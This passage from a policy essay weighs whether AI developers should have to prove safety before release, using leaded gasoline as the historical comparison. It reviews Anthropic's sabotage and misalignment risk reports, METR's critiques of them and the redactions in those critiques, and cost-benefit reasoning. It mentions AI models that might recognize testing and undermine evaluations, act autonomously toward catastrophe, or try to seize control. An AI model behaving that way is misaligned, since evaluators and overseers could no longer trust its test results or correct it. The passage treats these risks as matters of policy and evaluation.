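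Critics on the right and the left concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, made the argument in June. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, made it after the administration reportedly finished the framework in August and kept it secret. In October, Conner still could not tell which models the framework covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

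Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because it is arbitrary and comes after release. It also suggests that the government was less worried about Fable than annoyed with Anthropic, which had tried to limit military uses of its models. Unlike the Surgeon General in 1925, the administration has shown that it can keep a product off the market. But it has not said what evidence would persuade it to allow one, so developers cannot prepare a safety case that meets its standard.

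### Whether developers could meet the burden

Anthropic already publishes something close to a safety case. It began with a trial run in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that led to catastrophe. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had eight main claims about misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend.

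Anthropic claims that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere, and unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". It gives four arguments, drawn from its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of the models themselves. It words the conclusion of each argument more weakly, as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together the four could support the stronger claim, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. A model that recognized when it was being tested could undermine several at once, and Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations. To apply a limit of 1 in 100,000, a regulator would also have to know what probability each of these phrases stood for.

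METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

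This was the inability argument from the 2024 papers. It may well have been correct in July, but Anthropic will not be able to use it for a model capable of causing a catastrophe.

An earlier review had reached a similar conclusion. In a February report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4.6 model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small internal survey about how staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone, but it was persuaded by evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of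 any public report that the model had automated a key field.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) likewise based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident. A developer that has to prove safety before release cannot use such evidence, although it could collect some by releasing a model to a few customers first. Hayhurst's 1925 defense of leaded gasoline relied on the same kind of evidence, which is good for detecting quick, obvious harms but poor for detecting others.

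Anthropic would probably have failed both times under a rule that strictly required developers to prove safety first, even though the reviewers thought its models posed little risk. Such a rule would sometimes hold back a safe product for lack of proof, just as Kehoe's rule kept a harmful one on sale.

Better documentation alone would not fix this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to seize control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra considers most company safety claims too vague to verify or disprove, and therefore thinks outside groups should spend less effort checking safety cases and more effort producing their own evidence. If Cotra is right,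 a government that adopted affirmative safety tomorrow would have to either refuse nearly every advanced model or approve some based on expert judgment.

### What evaluators may see and publish

The reviewers for METR's October review worked only from the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR says the company's comments led only to minor changes and did not alter the review's conclusions. Ethyl had a similar power over the Bureau of Mines in the 1920s, but METR disclosed Anthropic's veto right at the top of its review.

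The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. Anthropic gave up its veto over the team's reports but kept the right to make narrow redactions. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It added that evaluators could examine the evidence on the public's behalf.

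METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, showed the limits of this arrangement. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, since a company whose models help build their successors might advance faster than outsiders can check. Between August and October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

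Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say where the redactions mattered, and it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

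Access to the private documents made a difference. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Brinsa writes, the company thought it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which readers of the public report would have had little reason to suspect.

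Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, especially for people worried about the pace of AI, but it justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, not from a regulator. A drug company can keep trade secrets from the public but must still show them to the FDA, which decides whether it may sell the drug. METR has no such authority. It can only try to persuade the public, which cannot see most of the evidence METR relied on.

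## How far the lead case supports shifting the burden

### Who draws the comparison

People arguing about AI mention leaded gasoline more often than they mention Kehoe. Daniel Schmachtenberger, of the Consilience Project, argued on the podcast The Great Simplification (2024) that if a technology has a real chance of causing irreversible catastrophe, the burden of proof "should be on proving safety, not the other way around." He cited leaded gasoline, which the law restricted only after Americans had lost, by his count, a billion IQ points. He expected AI to be worse because it is more powerful and spreads faster, and nobody would be able to study the harm and then undo it.

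The harm from leaded gasoline was only partly reversible. Children's blood lead fell after the government cut lead in gasoline, but the children already harmed did not recover.

Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024) compares a rogue superintelligence to mustard gas, which governments outlawed in 1925. It compares leaded gasoline to useful AI products with bad side effects, such as Amazon's hiring software, which learned to rate women lower, or a companion chatbot that makes lonely people lonelier. Leaded gasoline is probably more like these products than like a rogue superintelligence, because TEL did what its makers advertised and the damage built up slowly. Most proposals to make AI developers show safety first, however, are about sudden catastrophes.

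*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses tobacco and fossil fuels to show how industries have delayed regulation by calling for more evidence. Tobacco is a good example of an industry spreading doubt, but lead is more useful for thinking about the burden of proof, because Kehoe stated his rule openly and it would have delayed action even if everyone involved had been honest.

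In a 2023 online debate, a skeptic of pausing AI used leaded gasoline to argue against putting the burden of proof on AI companies, which an advocate of a pause had called its "rightful place". The skeptic said that inventors have hardly ever carried that burden. Societies usually let people adopt a technology and add controls once they have seen the damage, the skeptic argued, as they did with DDT, PCBs, asbestos and leaded gasoline, and even the FDA began requiring proof of safety only in 1938. Another participant replied that the companies building AI are best able to show that it is safe, and that letting them demand proof of danger from everyone else was "a really bad incentive". This participant added that makers of houses, bridges and toys already have to meet safety rules. The skeptic said that those rules came from decades of experience with the products.

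The skeptic was mostly right about the history, but all four examples are notorious for the harm they did before anyone controlled them. The list is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out every technology that never needed controls.

One participant then proposed a compromise in which critics would first have to show that a type of technology could be dangerous, and each maker would then have to show that its own product was safe. The skeptic thought this made sense, but saw it as a reason to regulate particular systems rather than pause them all. Ethyl would have lost under this rule in 1925, because lead was a known poison and TEL had just killed workers. People still disagree about whether critics have shown that AI could be dangerous. The participant who proposed the compromise cited surveys as proof that they have, but surveys only show that people are worried, and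 the worry could be mistaken.

### Where AI resembles leaded gasoline and where it differs

The makers of TEL paid for most of the research on it, and AI developers likewise hold much of the evidence about their own models. Casper and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. The chatbot could not hurt anyone directly, but other developers could have learned from the failure.

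But AI companies do not dominate the field as Kehoe did. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) analyzed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law. The study measured citations rather than influence, and a company that keeps its best evidence secret would also cite little. Still, AI regulators can consult far more outside research than the Surgeon General could in 1925.

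In both cases, people who don't use the product bear much of the risk. People breathed leaded exhaust whether or not they drove, and someone who has never used a chatbot could die in an attack planned with the help of one.

The evidence of danger is weaker for AI than it was for leaded gasoline. Lead was a known poison, and only the dose from exhaust was in doubt. No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale that supporters of these proposals fear. But waiting for proof is riskier with AI if the proof would be the catastrophe itself. Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it was lost in 1986. Those flights helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings.

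Another difference is that leaded gasoline harmed the public only once people burned it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that a company's own use of a model could pose unacceptable risks, and that thieves could steal a model the company had only stored. If so, Kehoe's choice of whether to sell comes too late, and a developer would need to start producing evidence before training the model.

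AI also has many more uses than TEL, which did one job and had substitutes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes possible benefits in fields from farming to medicine. People would therefore lose much more from a ban on AI than they would have from a ban on TEL. But a safety rule would usually delay one new model, and people could keep using the older ones. The loss would be whatever benefits the new model adds, for as long as the delay lasts.

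Finally, banning leaded gasoline gave a country cleaner streets whatever its neighbors did, but restricting domestic AI companies protects a country less if a foreign rival builds the same system and the damage crosses borders. One commenter on *Reframing the burden of proof*, an online post that called for companies to prove their models safe, worried that strict rules could let a less responsible developer build such a system first.

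Schmachtenberger considers this sort of argument the worst case of motivated reasoning he has seen. He may be right about the motives, but a convenient argument can still be true. The lead industry's claim that it had no alternative to TEL was also convenient, and it was false. Governments should therefore check what rivals can build rather than rely on a developer's claims.

### Objections to using the case

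In 1975, while the courts were still reviewing the EPA's rule, J. F. Cole of the lead industry argued that nobody can prove safety. He had a point, since a product that has harmed nobody so far may still harm its next user. People make the same complaint about AI. One participant in an online discussion thought that requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt would effectively ban all AI development, because it was unclear what such a proof would look like.

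The usual reply, which Wasil and colleagues also give, is to ask for a low enough risk instead of certainty. This solves the logical problem but leaves a practical one, because ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, and nobody can test for a global catastrophe that way.

Another commenter on *Reframing the burden of proof* preferred the term "burden of evidence". The commenter expected that, in practice, a company would report that it had spent a certain amount on attacking its own model and had found no problems. A company could do that, but the 1926 study of 252 men was also an honest search that found no serious problem, and it was far too small. Such a requirement would be useful only if the regulator decided in advance how hard the company had to look.

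Cole's argument also counts against Kehoe's rule, since for decades nobody could prove conclusively that leaded gasoline harmed the public, either.

Another objection is that lead is an example chosen with hindsight. Supporters of the comparison can answer that people saw the danger at the time. Changing Lanes cites Alice Hamilton's warning in 1925 and adds that Midgley had already shown that alcohol would stop engine knock. According to the essay, GM suppressed this solution because it could not patent alcohol. Alfred Sloan, who ran GM, claimed that the country would not have enough grain left to make alcohol after feeding people and livestock.

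The essay's criticism of GM is too harsh here, because cost and convenience, as well as patents, gave the company reason to prefer lead. But Sloan's point about grain did not apply to benzene.

So the companies had both warnings and alternatives, but one case cannot show how often such warnings turn out to be right. The skeptic in the 2023 debate cited a survey of 20 countries in which 70 percent of Russians and 62 percent of Italians considered genetically modified food unsafe, despite a strong scientific consensus that it is safe. The comparison is a little unfair, since the warnings about lead came from specialists and the survey measured public opinion. Still, anyone judging a general rule would have to count the false alarms as well as the disasters. The lead case does show how long a mistake can last when the people who could discover it have little reason to look.

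Precaution can also do harm. One commenter on *Reframing the burden of proof* agreed that AI companies should carry the burden but thought aviation was a better model than the FDA, because the FDA had kept comparatively safe and effective medicines off the market. A ban on TEL could also have done harm if refiners had turned to poisonous benzene instead.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case against precaution in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, because people and institutions are slow to adopt new tools. They argue that restricting who can build powerful models would concentrate power and make society more fragile. They would rather build resilience by strengthening society's defenses so it can withstand and recover from harm from any source.

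The argument for resilience is a good one for many AI risks. Better computer security, for example, stops human hackers as well as AI, so it is worth having even if the worst fears about AI are wrong. But resilience would have done little against lead, as Hamilton implied when she asked about controlling the whole country. The effective remedy was to take the lead out of the fuel. Resilience also depends on surviving the first failure, which people who fear extinction do not expect to do.

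### How much evidence to demand

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 coauthors argued that if governments adopt "highly committal" AI policies, the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard. Casper and colleagues object that such a standard favors risks that are easy to measure or have happened before. They add that five of the 17 had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. (It later added a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations.)

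Casper and colleagues also quote three calls for caution about regulation without attribution and invite readers to guess their origins. One comes from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing a California AI bill. The similarity between the quotations proves little, because an honest person with thin evidence would also ask for more. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who calls for such caution as the same.

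Casper and colleagues' more useful argument distinguishes between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, while process rules set procedures they must follow, such as registering models, reporting incidents or letting outsiders assess the risks. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence and cost companies much less.

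The California report, for which Bommasani was a lead writer, comes close to agreeing. Bommasani and colleagues count predictions, simulations and adversarial testing, as well as past harm, as evidence. They favor more disclosure, outside evaluations, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harm after release. Neither group would let a company insist, as Kehoe did, that critics first show an "actual hazard", but neither argues for holding back every frontier model until its developer has shown that it is safe.

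The lead case supports process rules more strongly than it supports affirmative safety. Even without knowing how dangerous leaded exhaust was, people in 1925 could see that Ethyl should not have the power to approve the Bureau of Mines' papers. A law could have made the company open its records and pay for independent studies before anyone settled that question, though somebody would still have needed the authority to act on the results.

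### Weighing the two mistakes

A simple calculation shows why people can agree about the evidence and still disagree about the default. Let *p* be the chance that a product does serious harm, *H* the loss from allowing a harmful product, and *D* the loss from holding back a safe one. On average, allowing the product costs *pH*, and holding it back costs (1 − *p*)*D*. Holding back is better when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or *p* > *D*/(*H* + *D*).

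If *H* is 99 times *D*, holding back is better whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1 percent. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. The philosopher Huw Price likewise argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

For leaded gasoline in 1925, *H* was large because the whole country would breathe the exhaust, and *D* was fairly small because other additives existed. Someone who saw only a 10 percent chance of serious harm should still have held the fuel back if *H* was more than nine times *D*. Aub's uncertainty was therefore a reasonable basis for waiting.

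With AI, people disagree about all three quantities. In a passage from *AI Snake Oil* quoted by Casper and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates of the risk from human-level AI "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate them. Supporters of precaution can correctly answer that a government has to decide anyway, and that allowing a model makes sense only if *p* is below the threshold. But if reasonable estimates of *p* range from 0.1 to 10 percent and the threshold is 1 percent, the formula cannot settle the argument.

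The dispute over *H* is about whether society could recover. When Nate Soares, who cowrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, appeared on The Great Simplification (2025), the host compared the danger to nuclear war and runaway global heating, both far worse than the harm from lead. If *H* includes human extinction, the threshold falls almost to zero, and even a far-fetched risk could justify holding a model back. Skeptics are right to distrust a calculation that gives the same answer whatever the evidence, but they still need to show that the risk is far-fetched, and pointing to the size of the loss doesn't show that.

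As for *D*, delaying one model by a few months might do little harm. A ban that lasts until scientists reach a consensus could deprive people of decades of better medicine, and opponents would also count the advantage it gives to foreign rivals.

Rivals also change the calculation. If there is a 90 percent chance that a rival would cause the same harm anyway, holding back prevents only a tenth of the expected harm. When *H* is 99 times *D*, this raises the threshold from 1 percent to about 9 percent. But if the rival is equally likely to provide the same benefits to the same people, *D* also shrinks to a tenth and the threshold returns to 1 percent. The objection about rivals is therefore strongest when the harm would spread everywhere but the benefits would stay with whoever built the system.

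The formula also leaves out what could be learned from testing. Suppose *p* is 0.5 percent and *H* is again 99 times *D*. The expected loss is about 0.5*D* from allowing the product and about *D* from holding it back, so the formula favors allowing it. Suppose also that the company can run tests that catch 80 percent of harmful products and reject no safe ones, and that the expense and delay of testing amount to a loss of 0.1*D*. Testing first and releasing only what passes brings the total expected loss to about 0.2*D*, less than half that of immediate release. A government could therefore have good reason to require tests even when the risk is too low to justify a ban.

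Companies can also learn from a product's use, but only if harm appears quickly, people recognize it, and someone can withdraw the product in time. Lead did its harm slowly, and people mostly didn't recognize it. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice may be easier to catch and correct, but a developer cannot withdraw a stolen copy of its model.
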